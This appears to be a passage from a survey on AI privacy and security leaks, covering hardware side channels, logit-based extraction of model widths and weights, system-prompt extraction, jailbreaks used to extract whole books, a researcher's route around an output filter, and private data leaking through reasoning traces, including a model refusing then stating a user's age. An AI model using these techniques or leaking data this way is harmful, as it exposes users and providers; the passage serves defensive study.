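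The free first guess is a separate weakness because it is all someone needs to check one account number. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess at an unpredictable secret will rarely be right, which is true when someone is trying to recover an unknown prompt. Mirage normally keeps a separate count for each logged-in user, so each extra account would give an attacker another free guess. A provider can set the allowance to zero, but in one test this raised the wait for an honest user's first sensitive request from 150 to 417 milliseconds. This setting would hide the timing of the first probe but not the effect on the listeners.

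To meet the objection in full, a provider would have to delay the listeners too. Sun and Xiao describe a single-machine system that keeps a timetable of what would have happened without any cache hits between customers, and releases every answer on that timetable. Because the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. Customers then wait slightly longer than they would with separate caches, and only the provider benefits from the sharing.

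## Signals from the hardware, and protected computing as a defence

A chip draws power and emits electromagnetic radiation as it works, and separating caches and padding packets don't hide these signals. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations if they reveal information, and the US government has long studied them under the code name TEMPEST. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper with fairly cheap equipment could pick up a computer screen's radiation from a distance and reconstruct the picture. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes to do its secret calculations can reveal its encryption key.

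Researchers who study AI chips have borrowed the idea of recovering a secret in small pieces. An encryption key is too long to guess all at once, but a device uses it a little at a time, so an attacker can test guesses about each part against measurements. The same approach can work on a neural network's weights, because the chip combines them with inputs that the attacker may know. But the job is far bigger, since a common type of key is 16 bytes long and even a small language model has about a billion weights.

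### Why power use depends on the data

A chip stores numbers as bits, and changing a bit uses a little energy. Suppose a register, a small storage slot in the processor, holds 0110. Overwriting it with 1001 changes all four bits and takes slightly more power than overwriting it with 0101, which changes only two. The changing current also produces a changing electromagnetic field, which a probe or an antenna can pick up.

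A network builds up each result as a running sum of inputs multiplied by weights:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j,

where x_j is an input that the attacker knows, w_j is the secret weight and s_j is the sum so far. For every possible value of w_j, the attacker predicts how many bits will change when s_j replaces s_(j−1), and does this for many different inputs. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one, and the attacker moves on to the next weight. This takes a great many measurements, because the chip is doing thousands of other calculations at the same time.

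A network's structure is easier to recover. Large layers take longer to run than small ones, and different kinds of layer use memory in different patterns, so a single recording can reveal the sequence of layers.

### Recovering a model's structure

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recovered the weights of small networks and the number of layers and neurons in them. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered the structure of larger networks with a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *TPUXtract*, report 99.91% accuracy in recovering the structure of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices. Their test models included ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition network.

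These attacks all required physical access to the hardware. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) presented an attack that works from several metres away with the receiver hidden in a backpack. Across five consumer graphics cards, it identified a model's layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings, such as width, with 94.0%. In tests on one card, accuracy for layers was about 87% at five metres but 42% at seven, and a concrete wall made little difference. Accuracy for layers dropped to about 70% on a card from a different generation than the one used to train the attack.

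An attacker on a shared machine may not need an antenna, because Nvidia's software lets ordinary users read a chip's power draw and temperature. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings on an A40, a data-centre GPU, to identify the family of a language model 95% of the time and of an image model 91% of the time. The candidates were eight public models of each type, which made the task easier than identifying a model without a list of candidates. Nvidia replied that operators should turn off such readings for confidential computing and for GPUs divided among tenants.

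Knowing a model's structure helps an attacker build a similar model and use it to practise deceiving the original. The attacker would also need the weights to make a working copy.

### Recovering the weights

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) attacked an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and drones. With a probe close to the chip, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers. They needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect, and then about six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate a billion weights would take over 11,000 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The researchers could not extract all of this network's few million parameters, but they thought a well-funded company or a state could. Nvidia acknowledged the findings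 and advised users to prevent physical access.

A later attack by some of the same researchers needed far fewer recordings, typically 100,000 to 300,000. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) modelled the combined power use of 32 parallel calculations instead of one, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a newer Jetson.

The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a consumer graphics card, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. For each of three sets of weights, they assumed they already knew the first seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one set, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is good evidence that the signal carries information about the weights, but the researchers say that exploiting the signal from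 a distance is "not yet practical".

An attacker may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and an attacker who recovered only those would have the company's own contribution. A smaller set is easier to recover, but a large model in a data centre runs across many GPUs, each with many processing units, so an attacker might need several probes inside a guarded building. Xiao and colleagues left models that run on several GPUs to future work. Stealing a frontier model this way therefore looks unlikely, and the more realistic target is a model inside a product that the attacker can buy and open.

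### Recovering what users wrote

Running a model at home keeps prompts away from routers and providers, but someone who can place a probe near the hardware may still be able to recover text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* describes an attack using a probe under the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running Llama 3.2 1B. In 97.2% of cases, the attack correctly identified which of 50 health and privacy words the model was producing. For words absent from the attacker's training data, the correct token was among the top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, in 67% of cases.

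The attack also recovered the key word from 88.7% of the users' prompts. But every prompt told the model to repeat that word, so identifying the output revealed most of the prompt. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used a hardware signal to mark the right moment in each recording. An ordinary conversation would be much harder to recover.

In a data centre, the power readings in Nvidia's software are a more plausible route to users' information. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size set of numbers, called a recurrent state, which replaces part of the KV cache. In the model they tested, this state influenced which parts of the network handled the next token, so the same public request could cause different amounts of work depending on what a user had written earlier.

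The researchers ran the model in one partition of an A100 GPU, which an operator can divide among tenants, and measured the power draw of the whole chip. From this they estimated the ages of 60 fictional authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median. In a more realistic test, where one account without special rights both sent the requests and read the power, the error was 9.6 years. That account had to be able to add requests to the victims' stored sessions, which most services presumably wouldn't allow. Estimates this imprecise reveal little about any one person, but the experiment shows that dividing a GPU's memory and processors among tenants doesn't separate their power signals.

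Horvath and colleagues write in *Kraken* that metal shielding would stop an attacker from picking up the signals across a room, but an attacker who can open the case can get past it. Software can make a nearby probe's measurements harder to interpret by shuffling the order of the calculations or mixing random numbers into them, though mixing in random numbers slows the model.

### Data left in memory

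An attacker can sometimes read another user's leftover data directly from a chip, without measuring anything. A GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory, where a program keeps numbers it will soon need again. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs that didn't clear this area between programs. Anyone who could run a program on a shared GPU of this kind could copy whatever the previous program had left there.

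The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. In a demonstration, an attacker followed another user's chatbot session by collecting numbers that the model's last layer had left in GPU memory. The model was public, so the attacker could repeat its final calculation and recover the words of the answer. Apple fixed the flaw in its M3 and A17 chips, Qualcomm patched some devices, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory between programs. Earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia GPUs, so this kind of mistake was already known.

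### How protected computing works

Clearing memory protects one customer from the next, but the machine's operator can still read a prompt while the model is processing it. So can an intruder with the operator's access, which matters after the break-ins at AI providers that Dragos found. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The details vary between makers, but the main steps are these:

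1. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip, and stops the machine's own operating system from reading it.
2. As the protected program loads, the processor calculates a hash of it, which would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The processor signs the hash with an attestation key, which the chip's maker vouches for. Sending this signed statement to a user is called remote attestation.
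4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with those of programs it trusts.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can decrypt it.

For an AI model, the protection has to extend to the GPU. Nvidia has sold GPUs with this protection since the H100 in 2023. The protected program also checks the GPU's attestation and encrypts the data that travels between the CPU and the GPU.

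Attestation lets the user verify that a genuine chip is running a particular program. A program that saved every prompt to a log could pass the same checks, so somebody has to inspect the code to determine whether it is trustworthy.

Apple tried to address this with Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Under rules Apple announced in 2024, quoted by ComputerBase, a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software, which outside researchers can examine. Apple also designed the service so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server. In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised this design because it makes hardware leaks less useful, but noted that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so users still have to trust Apple not to vouch for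 a false server.

### The attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for these protected areas. As SecurityWeek describes it, the attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

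The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. When the data could take only a few values, the researchers could watch for repeats and build what Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) calls a dictionary, which matches encrypted values to the original ones. They used the attack to extract attestation keys.

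An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign false statements with it. They could run a model on an unprotected server, convince users' devices that the server was protected, and read every prompt. The researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's protection for GPUs. If users' devices accept any genuine chip, the attacker could take the key from a server they bought, without needing access to the provider's building.

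Intel replied that its protection still doesn't cover physical attacks of this type, as it had said about WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on older memory. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. A chip maker can reasonably say that it can't defend a machine against someone who has taken it apart. But customers then have to trust whoever has physical control of the servers, and many of them buy confidential computing to avoid that.

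Apple's plans for 2026 take this problem into account. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and says Apple does "not rely solely" on confidential computing. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, which nobody can alter undetected. It also requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers for components that could expose users' data, so a key stolen from one maker's chip should not be enough to pass off a fake server as genuine. Apple was still introducing these protections during the summer, so outsiders have had little time to test them.

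### Who can still watch

When confidential computing works, it stops the operator's administrators, intruders who control the machine's operating system, and other tenants from reading protected memory. It would probably have kept the thieves whom Dragos caught from reading prompts, as long as the providers decrypted the prompts only inside the protected area. Routers could still read the prompts unless the user's own device encrypted them for the protected program.

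Encrypting memory also does not hide the size and timing of network packets, or hits in a cache that customers share. Power readings remain available until the operator turns them off, which Nvidia recommends doing. In 2026, Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary program in one partition of their own A100 could still read the power draw of the whole chip.

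## What ordinary answers reveal about a model

A customer can learn a good deal about a model from its answers, without timing packets, testing a cache or measuring a chip's power. The answers depend on the model's weights, the operator's hidden instructions and the training text, all of which companies often want to keep private.

### Why scores give away a model's width

Before choosing a token, a model calculates logits, which are scores for every token in its vocabulary. The earlier layers reduce the whole text so far to a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token:

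z = W × g(p),

where p is the prompt, g(p) is its hidden vector and z is the list of logits. Engineers call h the model's width. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an outsider can work back from the scores to h.

Take an invented model with five tokens and a width of 2:

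| Token | Row of W (secret) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| no | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| never | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| always | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). An outsider sees only the columns of scores, but can notice that the column for prompt 3 is exactly twice the column for prompt 1 minus the column for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of those two columns, because a hidden vector contains only two numbers. The outsider will therefore never find more than two independent columns, and can infer that h is 2.

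The same reasoning works at any size. Let Q be a table with one column of logits for each prompt, and X the table of hidden vectors that produced them. Then

Q = W × X, so rank(Q) ≤ h,

where the rank is the number of independent columns. The rank reaches h once the outsider has tried at least h sufficiently varied prompts, as long as the vocabulary is larger than h.

Computers round their results, so the columns of a real model never cancel exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. For the invented model, these are about 10.9, 7.8 and 0. For a real model, rounding makes the values after the h-th tiny instead of zero, so the width is the number of values before the sharp drop. This method gave the width to within one for five of six public models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the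 drop came at 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The scores also let the outsider recover W, the final layer's weight matrix, except for an unknown change of coordinates. In the example, the columns for prompts 1 and 2 equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Further queries cannot determine that matrix, because a model with different weights and correspondingly different hidden vectors would give identical answers.

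### What it cost to measure commercial models

No commercial provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full lists of logits. But in early 2024, two features of OpenAI's API, the interface through which customers' programs use its models, together revealed almost as much. The API reported logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, for example to block unwanted words. A large bias could push an unlikely token into the top five, where its logprob became visible. By allowing for the bias and comparing each token with a fixed reference token, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of logits.

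OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try this on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for a dollar or two each. Recovering the whole final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. Measuring the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed all five widths, and the researchers agreed not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

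Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. Their guess is less certain than the measurement, since some LLaMA models have widths that are not powers of two, such as 5,120 and 6,656.

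The final layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. The result was important because outsiders had recovered some exact weights from a commercial language model through features that looked harmless.

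OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack cost about a tenth as much for a customer who could use biases and logprobs together, so refusing that combination makes it more expensive. Removing biases altogether blocks the attack, but it also takes them away from customers who had good uses for them.

### What current APIs still expose

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had stopped accepting biases and returned a logprob only for the token the model chose. Practice seems to vary more than that. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* notes that the options differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that a request for the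 top 20 logprobs worked on GPT-4.1 nano. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting logprobs from those models with reasoning switched off, while *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. Users' posts about older models can't establish what every current service returns, but a provider that has closed this channel on its newest model may have left it open on a cheaper one.

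Ellis and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from the most restricted kind of API, with one logprob per token and no biases. Their attack, NightVision, samples thousands of prompts repeatedly until many of the same tokens have turned up for many of the prompts. This gives a table of scores without gaps, and its singular values again indicate the width. To estimate the number of layers, NightVision then times the model's response to long prompts, using the approximation

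time ≈ α + β × L × S² × h,

where L is the number of layers, S is the length of the prompt in tokens, and α and β come from timing public models. With the width and the number of layers, an attacker can estimate the total number of weights.

Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of layers and total size were off by about 53% on average. Estimates this rough might distinguish a 3-billion-weight model from a 30-billion-weight one, but they wouldn't help much with copying the design. A typical target required about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million. Estimating width to within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method. Ellis and colleagues did not test any commercial service, where varying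 hardware and load would make the timing less reliable. The 2024 restrictions therefore seem to have worked, though not completely.

Withholding logprobs while still accepting biases would be a weaker defence. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could adjust the biases until the model chose a different token, and infer the scores from the size of the adjustment. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the actual values of logits. Even a full list of probabilities doesn't reveal these, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attack works because computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so the rounding of "logit plus bias" depends on the logit's actual size. Under specified assumptions about the arithmetic, Chen and Gong could recover two exact logits in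 at most 52 queries by watching only which token the model chose. In a separate experiment, they recovered a small model's whole final layer from its chosen tokens, again up to a change of coordinates. Providers can suppress the rounding leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias.

Providers that close these channels also lose a way to identify models. Each model's scores occupy their own h-dimensional space, so they can serve as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues showed that scores from one training checkpoint of a small model, Pythia, did not fit the checkpoints just before and after it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a more specific fingerprint. The final layers of a typical model place every hidden vector on a sphere, then stretch and rotate the sphere, so all the model's scores lie on an ellipse specific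 to that model. A customer who suspected a reseller of substituting a cheaper model could check using fingerprints like these. Finlayson and colleagues thought this benefit outweighed the harm to providers and suggested leaving the feature in place.

### Why hidden instructions come out

Most chat products begin every conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user doesn't see. It may set the assistant's name and tone, list forbidden subjects and describe the tools the model can use.

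The system prompt influences every probability the model produces, so an attacker can try to infer it from logprobs, as in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). Asking the model for the prompt is often enough, however. The model processes the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and it can repeat, summarise or translate any of that text. An operator can add an instruction to keep the rest of the prompt confidential, but that instruction is part of the same sequence, and the model's response also depends on what the user says. Training a model to refuse makes disclosure less likely but does not rule it out.

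A model that never quotes its instructions can still reveal them through its behaviour. If a shop's AI assistant agrees to a 10% discount and refuses 11%, the customer has learned the discount limit. Some services also display a model's reasoning text, which may mention instructions that the final answer leaves out.

A model may invent a plausible system prompt, so an outsider who obtains what looks like one needs to check whether it is real. The best check is to compare it with the original, which researchers can do when they have set up the system themselves. For a commercial product, they usually have to ask several times in different ways and see whether the answers agree. *Just Ask* (2026) took this approach, using AI coding agents to ask the questions, and reports success on all 41 models it tried. For OpenAI's o1, the consistency score was 0.91 across repeated attempts with the same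 method and 0.87 across different methods.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a comparison with the original system prompt. A model trained to describe itself a certain way may give the same description every time, whatever its instructions are. The 41 models included open ones such as Microsoft's phi-4, which a hosting company might well run without any system prompt. Nine of the 41 had no score for agreement between methods. The result shows that models readily produce consistent accounts of their instructions, but a 100% success rate probably overstates how often those accounts are accurate.

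Longer prompts are also harder to recover. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (November 2026) points out that earlier attacks treated the system prompt as simple text, whereas an agent's instructions may include program logic and detailed tool descriptions. Existing attacks did worse as prompts became longer and more structured, as operators added defences, and as services showed users less of the output. An operator can therefore make full recovery harder, but an attacker may need only one paragraph of the prompt.

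### What a system prompt should not contain

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as confidential or rely on it to enforce security. It recommends storing passwords and keys where the model can't read them and using ordinary software to decide what each user may do. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renamed the category "hidden context exposure", and it now covers any text an attacker can read back that the operator did not mean users to see. That includes tool descriptions and internal documents supplied to the model. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists it eighth of ten.

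There are still reasons to hide the prompt. OWASP's own examples include a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000, and prompts that reveal what a filter looks for or what an administrator's account can do. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who obtains only the names and parameters of the model's tools. Even without a password, the attacker then has specific targets for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. A competitor could also quickly copy a prompt that a company may have spent months refining.

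The bank example is a weaker argument for keeping the prompt secret than it seems. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, a customer who knows the figure still can't exceed it. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer might persuade the model to allow a larger payment without ever reading the prompt. Secrecy mainly slows attackers down, which is useful as long as publishing the prompt wouldn't cause an emergency.

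### Memorising a text and reproducing it

Training data is harder to protect than a system prompt because the developer can't simply delete a sentence from a finished model. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that particular passage, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage, and a model may have memorised far more than anyone can extract.

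The probability that a model produces a passage of n tokens after a prompt p is

Pr(y₁ … yₙ | p) = Pr(y₁ | p) × Pr(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

If a model gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would produce a given five-token phrase about 3% of the time, but a given 50-token passage only about once in 10^15 attempts. A verbatim match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, and researchers commonly treat that length as the minimum. They usually test for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes a version of this test that always takes the most likely token, and so gives a yes or no, from one that calculates the probability of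 the exact continuation.

Chatbots are hard to test for memorised text because they are trained to reply to a text, not to continue it. For a time this made them seem safer than they were. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of training data from open models. They then found that ChatGPT's training as an assistant had mostly hidden its memorised text without removing it. When they made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot, it emitted training data 150 times as often as normal.

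### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and if it came close to the real text, kept asking for more. They supplied no other text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak, getting past the models' safety training by sending many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

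They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order and in long passages:

recall = m / |B|,

where |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of matched words. To find m, a program located identical runs of words, joined runs separated by only a few differing words, and discarded any resulting passage with fewer than 100 matching words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

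| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Recall | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of three more: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first Harry Potter chapter, though it may still have memorised the second.

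Recall doesn't count passages that come out in the wrong order, so it can understate extraction. It also leaves out everything else the model wrote, so a high score doesn't mean that a reader would get a clean copy. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* had a recall of 97.5% but repeated long stretches.

The choice of runs matters more. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised heavily, tuned the settings separately for each model and generally reported the best run. For Gemini, they tuned the settings on the first Harry Potter book itself. They say that the figures describe particular experiments and can't be used to rank the models. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training, and none of the models could get past the opening. This is reassuring, but because the attempt ended there, it didn't produce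 a recall score for an unseen book to compare with the others. Even so, a 6,000-word near-verbatim passage is very hard to explain except by memorisation.

### How short a match can count

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) reported even more extensive extraction, using a much looser measure. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them a little further on examples that taught them to expand plot summaries into full prose. It then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not among the examples, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

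Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the headline figure is invalid. It counts any run of five words that appears anywhere in the book, even a phrase like "two cups on the table" that any competent writer could produce. The researchers generated 100 answers for every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book, which gave many chances for accidental matches. Each match also counted everywhere the phrase occurred in the book. The summaries used as prompts were about half as long as the excerpts and often contained phrases from them. The study removed overlaps of five words or more between prompt and match, but shorter borrowings could remain. Cooper also objects that the study did not compare the results with those for books the models could not have seen.

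Cooper co-wrote the January study and so isn't a disinterested judge, but these criticisms can be checked against the published method and seem right. They don't invalidate all of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Cooper accepts that its longest passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text. The paper also found that fine-tuning on synthetic text had no comparable effect, and treats this as a sign that the books came from the original training. That is useful evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show how many of the five-word matches were accidents.

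Testing a model on text it has never seen can show how much of its apparent memorization is guessing. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. It correctly completed 7.5% of the ten-token endings from its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from comparable articles it had never seen. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore good guesses. Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen sentence can be even more misleading. The researchers used this method to get Llama 2 13B to output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

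The same method can also reveal memorisation that nobody could exploit. Some 50-token passages from books had a probability as low as 10^−27 under Llama 3.1 70B, but comparison with an unseen text showed that this was still too high for a model that had not memorised them. No attacker could sample often enough to see such a passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if the evidence of memorisation is sound and the model would almost certainly produce the text within a realistic number of attempts.

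This matters for privacy as well as copyright. A phone number or password is much shorter than 50 tokens, so a rule designed for long passages would miss some of the most harmful leaks. A leak of a random ten-digit number is at least easy to recognize, because a model with no information about the number would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing it.

### Filters, deduplication and differential privacy

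An output filter compares an answer with protected texts and stops it if they match too closely. Ahmed and colleagues ran into such safeguards. Gemini's service at first stopped returning text and referred to its rules on reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers got past this by changing the settings. They could then often send hundreds of requests in a row without interruption. They notified the four companies in September 2025, and 90 days later the method still worked on some of the systems. These results are weak evidence about the companies' newer models, but they show the limits of filtering. A filter makes extraction harder but leaves the memorised text in the weights. It also needs a list of what to protect, which a company can compile more easily for famous novels than for private phone numbers.

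Deduplication removes repeated text before training. Models are much more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in the training data, so this reduces memorisation and saves computing time. It can't guarantee that a model won't memorise a passage that appears only once. It may also miss copies that differ slightly, and pieces of a popular book remain on the thousands of pages that quote it.

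Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. Let M be the training process, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and every set S of possible finished models,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε limits a ratio between probabilities, unlike the ε in the theorem about shared caches, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. When ε is small, the finished model would have been almost as likely without the record, so nobody can learn much about the record by studying the model. If δ is zero, an attacker who tries to tell whether the record was in the training data has an advantage of at most

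(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

Differential privacy's upper bound on a membership-inference attacker's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.05 when ε is 0.1, 0.46 when ε is 1, and over 0.999 when ε is 8. A developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε has therefore promised very little. When ε is large, the proof no longer rules out leakage, though the model may not leak.

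To get the guarantee, developers limit how much any one record can change the weights in each training step and add random noise to the result. Both tend to make the model less accurate, and stronger protection requires more noise. The guarantee applies to a single record, so if the same phone number appears in k records, the limit on the ratio rises from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, one appearance changes the odds by at most about 11%, but 100 appearances could change them by a factor of about 22,000. Removing duplicates before training keeps k small, but a program that looks for repeated paragraphs won't detect the same number in 100 different paragraphs.

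## What a model's reasoning gives away

Deduplication and differential privacy protect a model's training text, but not the text it is currently processing. Many models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a request before answering, and they often copy facts from the conversation into it. A hospital's assistant may spell out another patient's diagnosis in its reasoning and then refuse to reveal it in its answer.

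Private information in a reasoning trace can reach other people, because some products display the trace, logs may keep it, and some APIs carry it into the next turn of the conversation. Competitors also want traces, because good reasoning is useful for training a rival model. The same trace can therefore harm a patient whose details it contains or the company that built the model, and a defence against copying may not protect the patient.

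### Private data in the trace

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional person's profile, with 26 items such as age and health conditions, and a task such as booking a restaurant table. The model had to decide whether to reveal one of the items. The researchers told it to use placeholders instead of real data in its reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of their reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of traces contained real data.

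Some of this data then reached the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, then started reasoning again and stated it. On average, reasoning spilled into 5.55% of answers. Prompt injection could also expose the trace, and in about a quarter of cases the exposed trace contained private data that a similar attack on the system prompt had not revealed. All the models were open, and the researchers could see their full traces.

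Green and colleagues also made three models reason for longer by raising the limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of answers that revealed nothing inappropriate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12. Whether longer reasoning improves privacy therefore depends on who can see the trace. Two of the models also became less likely to share information that the task required, so longer reasoning seems to have made the models less likely to share anything in their answers.

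*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that for most models, leakage jumped as soon as any reasoning was possible, then stayed roughly level. For OpenAI's o3, it kept rising, to 53% at 1,035 tokens, partly because tighter limits often cut its responses short.

In one study's main experiment, prompting six models to reason step by step raised the average leakage rate from 52% to 86%. This increase probably overstates the effect of reasoning, because the prompt also told the models to recall the earlier conversation and fill in a final answer, which may have encouraged them to supply the leaked item. The user had provided that item, so repeating it to the same user would often be harmless.

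### Safe answers with unsafe reasoning

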